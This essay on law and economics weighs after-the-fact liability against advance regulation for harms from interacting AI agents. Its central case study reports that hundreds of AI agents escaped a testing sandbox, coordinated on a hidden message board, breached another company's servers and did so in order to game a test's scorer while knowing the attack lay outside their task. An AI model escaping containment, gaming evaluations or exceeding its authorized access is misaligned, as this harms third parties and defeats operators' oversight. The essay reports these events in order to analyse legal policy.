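# Liability After the Fact as a Substitute for Predicting Harms from Interacting AI Systems

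## The argument for charging for harm instead of predicting it

Governments have two main legal tools for controlling dangerous activities. Ex ante regulation sets rules, tests or permits that apply before any harm occurs, while ex post liability is a court-enforced duty to pay compensation afterward. Most risky activities fall under both. A driver, for example, needs a license and must also pay for a fence they knock down. How much a society should rely on each tool depends largely on who can foresee the harm, and artificial intelligence has made harm harder to foresee. Companies now run AI agents, systems that take actions such as buying, writing to databases or sending messages with little human direction, and these agents increasingly deal with other companies' agents. To write good safety rules for those dealings, a regulator would have to know what the combined systems will do.

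The law could make the developers and deployers of interacting AI systems pay for all the resulting harm, instead of relying on regulators to predict it. A developer is the company that trains an AI model or controls its design, and a deployer is the company or person that puts the system to use. Both would have to carry insurance so that there is money to compensate victims. Expecting to pay for accidents gives them a reason to work out how accidents might happen, and they know their systems better than any official does.

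### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a homeowner wants to cut down a tall tree close to a neighbor's garage. Under ex ante regulation, the town requires a permit, a licensed crew, or a rope on the trunk before the work begins. Under ex post liability, the town does nothing beforehand. If the tree falls on the garage, the neighbor sues, and the court may order the homeowner to pay damages equal to the loss.

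Whether the homeowner has to pay depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, people are liable only for harm that results from their failure to take reasonable care, which lawyers call due care. A homeowner who roped the trunk properly but lost control of the tree in a freak gust owes nothing, and the neighbor pays for the new garage. Under strict liability, people are liable for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, so the careful homeowner pays. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives, according to Steven Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory behind the argument for charging for harm from AI.

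Negligence also requires more of a judge than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the court has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it must also calculate how much care would have been reasonable and find out how much the defendant took. This is manageable for a fallen tree, but when several companies' software produced a loss together, deciding what precautions were reasonable is much the same problem that the regulator could not solve, though the judge has the advantage of hindsight.

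Harms from interacting agents are hard to predict because the agents react to one another. A deployer can test its own agent in the situations it expects, but it cannot test it against agents that other companies keep private or have not built yet, and those agents will respond to whatever its own agent does. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through scenarios in a smart electricity grid and in social welfare, and concludes that feedback loops and shared signals can destabilize a whole system even when every agent stays within its set limits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how control weakens as more owners join. A company that owns every agent can change any of them, while companies that share a marketplace depend on rules they have agreed,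 and no authority governs the whole of the open internet. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty regarding what this looks like at scale". When its researchers put three Claude agents with incompatible instructions into one software project, the agents came into conflict.

### Shavell's four factors

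In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) asks when society should make injurers pay after harm occurs and when it should set safety rules beforehand. He argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they will be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

Liability usually has an advantage over regulation because the people who create a risk tend to know more about it than a regulator does. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a backyard tree that might damage a neighbor's garage. The person cutting the tree knows more about that risk than an authority would, and under liability that person decides how careful to be. Liability does not always have this advantage. Judging whether a chemical causes cancer may take epidemiologists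 whom a small factory does not employ, and some dangers, such as speeding past a school, are so obvious that a regulator needs no special knowledge to forbid them.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. A firm with $1 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so the threat of a larger judgment does not make it more careful. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell's examples of this problem include hotel fires and collapsing dams. A rule that requires sprinklers, by contrast, applies to a hotel regardless of its assets.

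Regulation also has an advantage over liability when those who cause harm might not be sued. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, may discover it decades later, or may each have lost too little to make suing worthwhile. Shavell gives the example of a person with lung cancer who cannot tell whether it came from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Someone who loses money because six companies' agents reacted badly to one another has similar trouble identifying the cause.

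Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation. A regulator has to check everyone, including the great majority who will never hurt anybody, while courts act only after an accident. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, added that courts should tend to examine conduct in more detail than inspectors do, because they look at it only after harm. Each case is expensive, however. Estimates that Shavell (2008) collected in *Liability for Accidents* suggest that the system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, litigants' time and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. Ordinary accident insurance compensates people far more cheaply, so Shavell concluded that lawsuits are worth their cost only if they make people more careful. By the same reasoning, liability for AI harms is worth its cost only if it changes how developers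 and deployers behave.

Put together, the factors do not favor liability alone, and Shavell's 1983 model shows why. Each firm chooses an amount *x* to spend on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm *h*, which is larger for some firms than for others. The best outcome for society makes the total of *x* + *p(x)h* as small as possible. A firm under strict liability looks at a smaller sum. If *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is what the firm owns, it minimizes

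*x* + *p(x)* · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) means whichever is smaller, the harm or the firm's assets. Whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the firm spends too little. It still spends more when it is more dangerous, at least until the harm exceeds its assets.

The regulator in the model has the opposite weakness. It can force firms to spend, but it knows only how *h* is spread across the industry, not each firm's *h*, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. The safest firms then spend too much and the most dangerous too little. Using liability and the standard together eases both problems. The standard sets a minimum for every firm, and liability pushes the dangerous firms above it. Because the dangerous firms no longer depend on the standard, the regulator can lower it, which reduces needless spending by the safe firms.

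Shavell gave a numerical illustration in which the harm from an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard is $86.12 of spending on care per firm. With liability alongside, the best standard depends on how much the threat of a lawsuit is worth:

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
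|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

If society had to choose between liability and regulation, liability would be better in the top two rows and worse in the bottom one, where it adds nothing even as a supplement to regulation. Liability alone is the best policy only if victims always sue and firms can always pay. Replacing prediction with liability therefore requires those two conditions, or something close to them. Compulsory insurance is an attempt to ensure by law that firms can pay.

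### A $60,000 precaution

An example with a single firm shows what liability can do when a regulator miscalculates. Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to other people. For $60,000 a year, the company could add a check that cuts the chance to 1%. The check is worth buying because a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a $10 million harm lowers expected harm by $100,000 a year, which is more than the check costs. Shavell's 2005 survey gives the general test that a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the fall in probability multiplied by the harm.

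A regulator that has never run such an agent estimates that the check cuts the chance of harm by only 0.4 percentage points. On that estimate, the check saves $40,000 and costs $60,000, so the regulator doesn't require it. The rule would look worthwhile only if the estimate reached 0.6 points.

The strictly liable firm knows its own system, so its calculation is different. Without the check, it expects to pay $200,000 a year in damages. With the check, it expects to pay $160,000, made up of $100,000 in damages and $60,000 for the check. It therefore buys the check, and no official has to know how well the check works. If there is an accident, the court only has to measure the $10 million in harm. Under negligence, a court that shared the regulator's estimate would find that a firm without the check had behaved reasonably, and a firm that expected this ruling could skip the check and save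 $60,000.

The advantage of strict liability shrinks when a second firm shares the loss. Suppose that two companies' agents together cause the $10 million loss, that each company could cut the risk by one percentage point for $60,000, and that the court will split the bill evenly. Each company would save only $50,000 in expected damages by spending the $60,000, so neither does, although both precautions are worth having. Shavell's survey proves that when injurers act independently and strict liability divides the loss among them, none has enough reason to be careful. In theory, negligence does better. A firm that skimps while the other takes due care would face the whole $10 million, so both take care. But that works only if the court can say what due care was, which requires judges to make the predictions that strict liability spares them. This makes it hard to choose a rule for harms that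 several firms' AI systems cause together.

### Doing less, and paying in advance

The danger an activity creates depends on how much of it people do as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, found that negligence and strict liability affect the amount differently. A driver who always drives carefully will still hit a pedestrian now and then. Under negligence, the driver owes nothing for those accidents, so liability doesn't discourage unnecessary trips, even though every extra mile puts others at slightly more risk. Under strict liability, the driver pays for the accidents and makes a trip only if it is worth more than the risk it creates. A taxi company under strict liability adds the expected cost of accidents to its fares, so people take fewer rides.

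The purchasing agent example shows the same thing. Suppose the agent earns the company $120,000 a year before the cost of checks and accidents. Under negligence, the company buys the $60,000 check, keeps the other $60,000 and continues to run the agent, while outsiders bear an expected $100,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the check and the harm together cost the company $160,000 a year, so it switches the agent off. That is the right result, because the expected harm exceeds what the agent earns after the check. Courts rarely ask whether a defendant should have done less of something, because they would have to know what the activity was worth. Shavell's 2008 article extends the point to any conduct that is hard to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. The number of agents a deployer runs, and how attentively its staff watch them, seem to be conduct of that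 kind.

However, strict liability compensates victims in full, so they have less reason to limit their own exposure. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based only on how much care each side takes can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity. One can argue about whether drivers' or pedestrians' activity matters more, but it is harder to say whose matters more when two companies' agents trade with each other, since each company may be the injurer in one case and the victim in the next.

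Insurance turns a rare, large loss into a yearly expense. A manager can easily ignore a 2% chance of a $10 million judgment, since in most years nothing happens, but an insurer that covers the risk charges for it every year. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit, the premium equals the expected harm, which is $200,000 without the check and $100,000 with it. The company therefore saves $100,000 on its premium by spending $60,000 on the check. Insurance also keeps liability from deterring useful work. A cautious company that had to carry a $10 million risk alone might abandon an agent that did far more good than harm. Shavell's survey finds that, where such firms cannot insure, damages should be somewhat lower than the harm.

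All this depends on the insurer being able to see whether the company has installed the check. If it can't, it charges every company the same, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to install it. Economists call this tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss moral hazard. Insurers normally respond by covering only part of the loss. A law that requires full cover prevents them from doing this, and Shavell warned that it can then reduce care. Whether insurers can see enough of an AI system to price its risk is an empirical question.

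### Two different claims

People who favor liability for AI often merge two claims that need separate support.

One assumption is that developers and deployers predict harms better than regulators do. The example of the $60,000 check depends on this, because a company that shared the regulator's mistaken estimate would also have left the check out and paid for the accidents. The assumption is plausible for a company's own agents, since the company chose the model, wrote the instructions and keeps the logs. It is much weaker for dealings between companies, where each deployer knows its own system and very little about the others. Reid and colleagues find failures in these dealings that no single organization's controls can address. A regulator that gathered incident reports from hundreds of companies might know more about such failures than any one company does. In Shavell's 1983 model, the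 case for regulation strengthens when the regulator knows of a common danger that firms underestimate, and regulation is better than liability if the underestimate is large enough.

The other claim is that charging for harm helps even when nobody can predict the harm. Suppose a company's agent falls into an unforeseen loop with other agents, and the loop costs outsiders $1 million an hour. If the company must pay the whole loss, it owes $1 million if it stops the agent after one hour and $10 million if it takes ten. The prospect of that bill makes it worth watching the agents, shutting them down early, capping their spending, and running twenty of them instead of two thousand, even if the company has no idea how a loop might arise.

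This second claim is the stronger one for interacting systems, but it proves less than it may seem to. The company has to believe that something might go wrong, even if it cannot say what, or it will not pay anyone to watch. A regulator can also require activity logs and an off switch without foreseeing the loop. Liability adds pressure on matters of degree that are hard to write into rules, such as how closely to watch, how quickly to react and how many agents to run. Some of that pressure will discourage useful work, because a firm that cannot estimate its risk may cut back too much as easily as too little.

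Both claims face three objections. First, when many parties produce a harm together, victims may not be able to show who caused it, and each party may expect to pay only a fraction of the damages. Second, when a harm exceeds a company's assets and insurance combined, the company has no financial reason to prevent the part it could never pay for. Third, no payment can repair some losses, especially deaths, so liability imposed only after the harm comes too late for the victims.

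## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: one company and hundreds of agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. This ought to be the easiest case for the argument that companies should pay for whatever their agents do. The agents interacted and their combined behavior surprised OpenAI, but OpenAI was their only owner and could afford to pay, and Hugging Face detected and reported the attack.

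### From the first warning to the attack

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and turns off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, so that the results show their full ability.

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, traces the events behind the break-in to May 8, when an agent in a training run tried to break through to the internet to get files that its task required but that it could not reach. The attempt failed. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal OpenAI team noticed both the board and the forbidden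 access.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff who investigated traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Heavy agent traffic then made the store fail late on July 4, and responders did not find signs of the takeover until July 5. OpenAI shut the store down, closed the security holes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

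On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and by that evening some had found a new way out and set up another board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, for a total of six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. On the afternoon of July 11, nearly all the agents active there, roughly 700, were working on the attack.

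The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to OpenAI's report, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also opened five customer datasets, though Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

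Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alarm went off about separate activity inside OpenAI's systems. On July 20, the two companies compared their findings and learned that they were tracing the same stolen credentials.

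### Why the agents did it

When OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on July 21, it wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR gives a different explanation. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce a passing answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check the record of how they had obtained it and reject a cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox.

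The agents' behavior as a group mattered as much as that of any single agent. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could teach the rest something. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned work. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed much of this. However, OpenAI owned all the agents, kept their logs and could stop any of them.

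METR's account has limits. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They captured most of the activity but missed a small fraction. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its text notes otherwise.

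### Did the prospect of paying help?

OpenAI was already exposed to liability in June 2026, since negligence law applies to AI companies as it does to anyone else. It had foreseen the danger in general terms, as its report lists uncontrolled outbound traffic among the risks the sandbox controls were meant to address. It had also seen its agents get out in May and take over the package store in June, but its response failed. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have prompted it to act sooner.

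This fits poorly with the claim that a company that expects to pay for harms will try to predict them. An on-call team at OpenAI knew about the message board, but the people who could have weighed the value of the test against the danger did not understand it. A company that expects to pay for accidents has an incentive to get such news to its leaders quickly. Either that incentive has less effect than the theory assumes, or it was too weak in this case to matter.

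There is some evidence that the threat of liability was weak. In its July 21 post, OpenAI wrote that it was now imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", a slowdown it had chosen not to accept on June 27. It may never have to pay damages for that choice. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying there had been "no malicious intent". Delangue decided not to sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). In Shavell's model, a firm takes too little care when victims may not sue, and Hugging Face chose not to sue even though it knew exactly who had harmed it. Companies in the same line of business depend on one another, and that alone may keep many such claims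 out of court.

So the incident is fair evidence against relying on the present rules. It is much weaker evidence about strict liability backed by compulsory insurance, because OpenAI faced neither.

### The suits that followed

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, did sue OpenAI, filing in San Francisco on September 29. It argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, and it bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorization, and it does not ask for damages. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

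In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warning of "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" and suggesting that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). California opened an investigation in September and sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. That law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and obstructed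 the investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. As of early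 December, no ruling in the case was known.

Neither suit would make OpenAI pay for the harm it did to Hugging Face. If a court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $3.5 million, however much Hugging Face lost. A court could reach a larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but that sum would not depend on the harm either. The court orders that California seeks are closer to ex ante regulation, since a judge who grants them will have to decide what safeguards a laboratory needs. California's existing rules for frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

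### What Hugging Face would have to prove

If Hugging Face changed its mind and sued OpenAI for its losses in an ordinary negligence claim, it would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached that duty, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

People who create a danger must generally take reasonable care not to injure others, but this duty mainly protects people's bodies and property. American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court ruled against businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Most of Hugging Face's losses were probably the cost of staff time, outside experts and replacing credentials, so its lawyers would need to persuade a court that tampering with servers counts as damage to property, or that an exception applies.

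Hugging Face's case is strongest on breach of duty. OpenAI let the June run continue after an alarm, then restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its systems. OpenAI could reply that it had closed the holes it knew about and that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody had known of. It could also point out that other laboratories run similar tests. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can find a whole industry careless.

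Deciding this would take a lot of work. METR's investigators used roughly $400,000 in computing credits just to understand what the agents had done, and they did not examine whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

Causation would be easier to prove than in most AI cases, because the two companies had matching credentials and OpenAI had the transcripts. A California law, AB 316, would also bar OpenAI from defending itself on the ground that the agents caused the harm autonomously, though it could still dispute causation and foreseeability in other ways. OpenAI might also argue for lower damages, since the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems and credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Another company had made the faulty package store, so several parties contributed to the loss even though one company owned all the agents.

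Hugging Face would have more trouble under the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act lets victims sue, but its provisions on break-ins apply to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. A company's intent is the intent of its people, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. The agents' own plans do not count as OpenAI's intent, because the law does not treat software as a person whose state of mind can be attributed to its owner. The act also rules out civil suits over the negligent design of software. California's anti-hacking law is somewhat broader, since it covers anyone who knowingly causes unauthorized access, not only the person who carries it out. Knowledge would still be hard to prove, because OpenAI apparently learned of the break-in a week after it ended.

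### When surprise defeats a claim

Negligence law limits a careless defendant's liability to foreseeable kinds of harm. The standard example is a case from Sydney Harbour, where a ship's crew carelessly spilled oil that drifted to a wharf and caught fire. In 1961, the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for such Australian cases, held that the company operating the ship owed nothing for the fire damage, because a reasonable person would not have expected that oil to burn on water. American courts apply a similar limit, usually called proximate cause. They ask whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless.

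The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a court describes the harm. Hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would organize themselves to attack Hugging Face over a check that did not exist. But the sandbox was built to prevent a model with hacking skills from escaping and entering someone else's computers. Courts generally require that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about, which favors Hugging Face.

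OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", while California calls it "entirely foreseeable". At least one expert was surprised. A METR investigator titled a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence "The Hugging Face attack surprised me". But surprise is a poor defense for OpenAI. METR had also documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported, and OpenAI's own records from May and June are the best evidence that the incident was foreseeable.

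OpenAI would have had a much better defense that the attack was unforeseeable if it had happened on May 8, before the company had seen its agents pass notes or reach the internet. Under negligence law, each incident makes the next one foreseeable, but the first victim may get nothing. Similarly, the common law long held dog owners strictly liable for a bite only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was dangerous. Because AI systems change every few months, there may be many first victims.

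The limit also weakens the claim that making companies pay for harm makes them cautious even when nobody can predict what will go wrong. When a company's agent falls into a loop with other agents, a court applying negligence may hold the company liable for failing to act on what it noticed or should have noticed. But if the loop was a freak event, the company owes nothing for harm done in the first hours, so it has little reason to look for dangers no one has yet described.

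### Does strict liability escape the limit?

Strict liability removes the question of whether the defendant was careful, but American courts still limit it to harms from the dangers that justify imposing it. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), a logging company's blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mink killed their kittens. Blasting is a textbook case for strict liability, yet the Washington Supreme Court refused to apply it because the dangers that justify it for blasting are flying debris and violent shaking, not frightened animals. A defendant whose agents did harm in a wholly unexpected way could make the same argument.

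A claimant would first have to show that strict liability covers AI testing. Under the usual modern test, an activity must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A court would therefore have to consider foreseeability from the start. An intrusion into servers may not count as physical harm, and with more than a billion people using AI, a court might find the activity too common, although hardly anyone runs hacking tests with the safeguards off. Product liability, the other main route to strict liability, covers things that companies sell or distribute, but the model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

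Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, and the obstacles above support his view. A legislature could remove those obstacles by making owners pay for whatever their agents do, foreseeable or not, and some of the bills written since July try to widen liability. But consequences spread indefinitely, from Hugging Face to its customers and on to their customers, so a workable statute would need to limit how far liability extends, and insurers would need to know that limit to set a price.

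### Is there a gap to fill?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, argues that some acts by AI agents leave no one liable. The Hugging Face attack shows how this could happen. If 700 human employees had broken into a company to do better on a work assignment, each would have been liable. A court might well have made their employer pay too, however carefully it had supervised them, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. Software commits no legal wrongs, so its owner isn't liable in this way, and the victim has to show fault in some human decision.

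Maarten Herbosch and other legal scholars argue that ordinary tort law can handle harms from AI agents. People choose each agent's model, set its permissions, pick its safeguards and decide whether to keep going after an alarm. Negligence law can examine all of these decisions, and courts have adapted it to new machines many times without a special statute. The July incident supports this view up to a point. Juries know how to judge decisions like the June 27 advice and the July 7 restart, and a plaintiff could criticize them without explaining the agents' behavior.

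But that depends on someone having made a bad decision. As AI companies get better at containing their agents, a larger share of the remaining accidents will involve firms that did everything a court could reasonably ask, and these are the cases Weil has in mind. Herbosch's side can reply that the law has always left such losses with whoever suffers them, as when a homeowner's carefully roped tree comes down in a freak gust. Whether that is acceptable for AI agents depends on who can reduce the remaining danger. Hugging Face could patch its servers and watch for intruders, and it did stop the attack. It could not control how many agents OpenAI ran, how persistent they were, or whether their safeguards were on.

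## Collisions between self-driving cars: two automated systems and one accident

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody had to work out which company's software had done what. Two self-driving cars that collide at a junction usually have different owners, and often different makers. Neither owner was driving, and each car was reacting to the other. Of the harms that separate automated systems cause together, this should be the easiest for liability to handle, because crashes are frequent, physical and mostly minor, the cars record them, and there is rarely doubt about which two cars were involved.

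In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) imagines a future in which every car drives itself. He concludes that ordinary liability rules would do almost nothing to reduce collisions between these cars, and proposes that the owners or makers of colliding cars pay damages to the state instead of to each other.

### Why the ordinary rules cancel out

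Most lawsuits over crashes today depend on whether a driver was careless. When nobody is driving, that question no longer applies, and an obvious replacement is to make each owner strictly liable for the harm their car does to the other. Suppose Ann's car and Ben's car collide and each owner loses $25,000. Each owes the other $25,000, so the payments cancel and both end up $25,000 worse off, the same result as with no liability. The accident cost society $50,000, but each owner had only half of that at stake when choosing a car and deciding how far to travel in it.

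Shavell's example shows the effect on safety. Ann travels 10,000 miles a year and has 50 close encounters with Ben's car, each with a 0.3% chance of a crash. (Real crash rates are far lower.) For an extra $1,000 she could buy a car that cuts the chance to 0.25%, which would prevent an average of 0.025 crashes. At $50,000 a crash, that avoids $1,250 of harm, so the safer car is worth buying. But Ann bears only half the harm and would save $625, so she doesn't buy it. She also travels too much. Another 1,000 miles would cause an expected $750 of harm, of which she bears $375, so she makes the trips even if they are worth only $500 to her.

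In general terms, Ann chooses her mileage *m* and her spending on safety *s*. Let *B(m)* be the value of the travel to her, *a(s)* the number of crashes she can expect per mile, and *L* the loss to each person in a crash. She will maximize

*B(m)* − *s* − *m* · *a(s)* · *L*,

while the best outcome for society comes from maximizing the same expression with 2*L* in place of *L*.

Many legal scholars would make the manufacturers pay instead, but in Shavell's model this changes nothing either. Ann's manufacturer pays for Ben's losses and recovers the money from Ann, most efficiently through a fee of $375 for every 1,000 miles. Ben's manufacturer pays for Ann's losses. A crash therefore still costs her $25,000, this time through the fee. Shavell explains that a company that pays for every crash would build the same car as a company that pays for none, because without liability buyers bear their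 own losses, so they already want safer cars and will pay for them.

That result depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is. Shavell thinks this assumption is reasonable for models that sell in large numbers and are tested by independent bodies. If buyers don't know, making manufacturers pay helps, because an unsafe car then carries a higher fee. Few companies that buy an AI agent can judge its safety, so the argument that liability changes nothing is weaker for agents than for cars. The argument also requires each side to be as likely to suffer harm as to cause it. When a car hits a pedestrian, the payments don't cancel out, and Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may then work tolerably well if careless victims cannot collect.

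A negligence rule would lead manufacturers to build safe cars if courts could set the right standard, but Shavell doubts that judges could decide whether sensors should detect black ice or how cars should communicate with one another. People would still travel too much, as they do under any negligence rule.

### Paying the state

Under Shavell's proposal, Ann still pays $25,000 for the harm to Ben, but she pays it to the state, and Ben pays the state $25,000 for the harm to Ann. Neither is compensated for their own harm, so each bears the full $50,000.

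| Rule | Ann's own loss | Ann pays | Ann receives | Cost to Ann of a crash | Her saving from the safer car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 | $625 |
| Strict liability to the other owner | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $625 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $1,250 |

She spends the $1,000 only under the last rule. The result is the same if the manufacturers pay the state and pass on the cost in their mileage fees. Shavell credits the underlying idea to the economist William Vickrey, who argued in 1968 that each driver in an accident should bear the full cost of the harm to all the drivers involved.

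The same reasoning applies to any two parties who cause a loss together. Suppose the expected loss is 100 a year, and each party can spend 30 to reduce it by 40. If they split the loss, each would save only 20 by spending 30, so neither acts and the expected loss stays at 100. If each bears the whole loss, each saves 40 by spending 30, so both act. Together they spend 60 and reduce the expected loss by 80, to 20. The two companies with purchasing agents would likewise each have bought the $60,000 check if each had faced the full $10 million loss.

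The drawback is that the two sides together pay twice the harm, so Ann and Ben lose a total of $100,000 after a $50,000 accident. This doesn't make them too careful as long as they are strangers who choose their precautions separately, because each one's saving from extra care equals the real reduction in harm. But if one robotaxi company owned both cars, it would already bear the whole loss, and a further payment to the state would make it too careful. The same is true of two firms that plan their precautions together under a contract.

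Victims would need their own insurance, but Shavell argues that this matters little because many people already have it. The proposal would still strike many people as unjust. Whoever is liable for a car that was hit while standing at a red light would owe the state for the damage to the car that hit it. The economic defense is that the car in front also affects the risk, for example by how suddenly it brakes. There is less reason to withhold compensation from a bystander who has no influence over the risk, so one of the two payments could go to the bystander and the other to the state.

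Two other problems, concealment and inability to pay, matter more for AI agents than for cars. Ann and Ben would save $50,000 between them by keeping quiet about the crash. Shavell thinks the state could prevent this, because linked cars would record every collision and the law could require the system to report it. He doubts that the rule suits most other accidents, because the parties could hide them. Two companies whose agents have lost each other's money may hold the only records of it, and could settle privately. The rule also makes it harder for firms to pay, because each owes the full loss. A firm with $6 million can cover half of a $10 million loss, but not all of it.

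### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

No country is known to have adopted Shavell's proposal. Britain has legislated for the narrower problem of compensating victims without a long argument about software. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 extends compulsory motor insurance to cars that drive themselves. If such a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove fault. Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles on UK Roads* (2025) calls this "quasi-strict liability". The insurer may then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, that could include the company legally responsible for the self-driving system, under product liability law.

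A passenger injured when two automated cars collide could therefore claim from an insurer immediately and leave the insurers and manufacturers to argue about whose software failed. The companies would still need engineers and vehicle data to settle that, but they can afford engineers, and the passenger wouldn't have to wait for the result.

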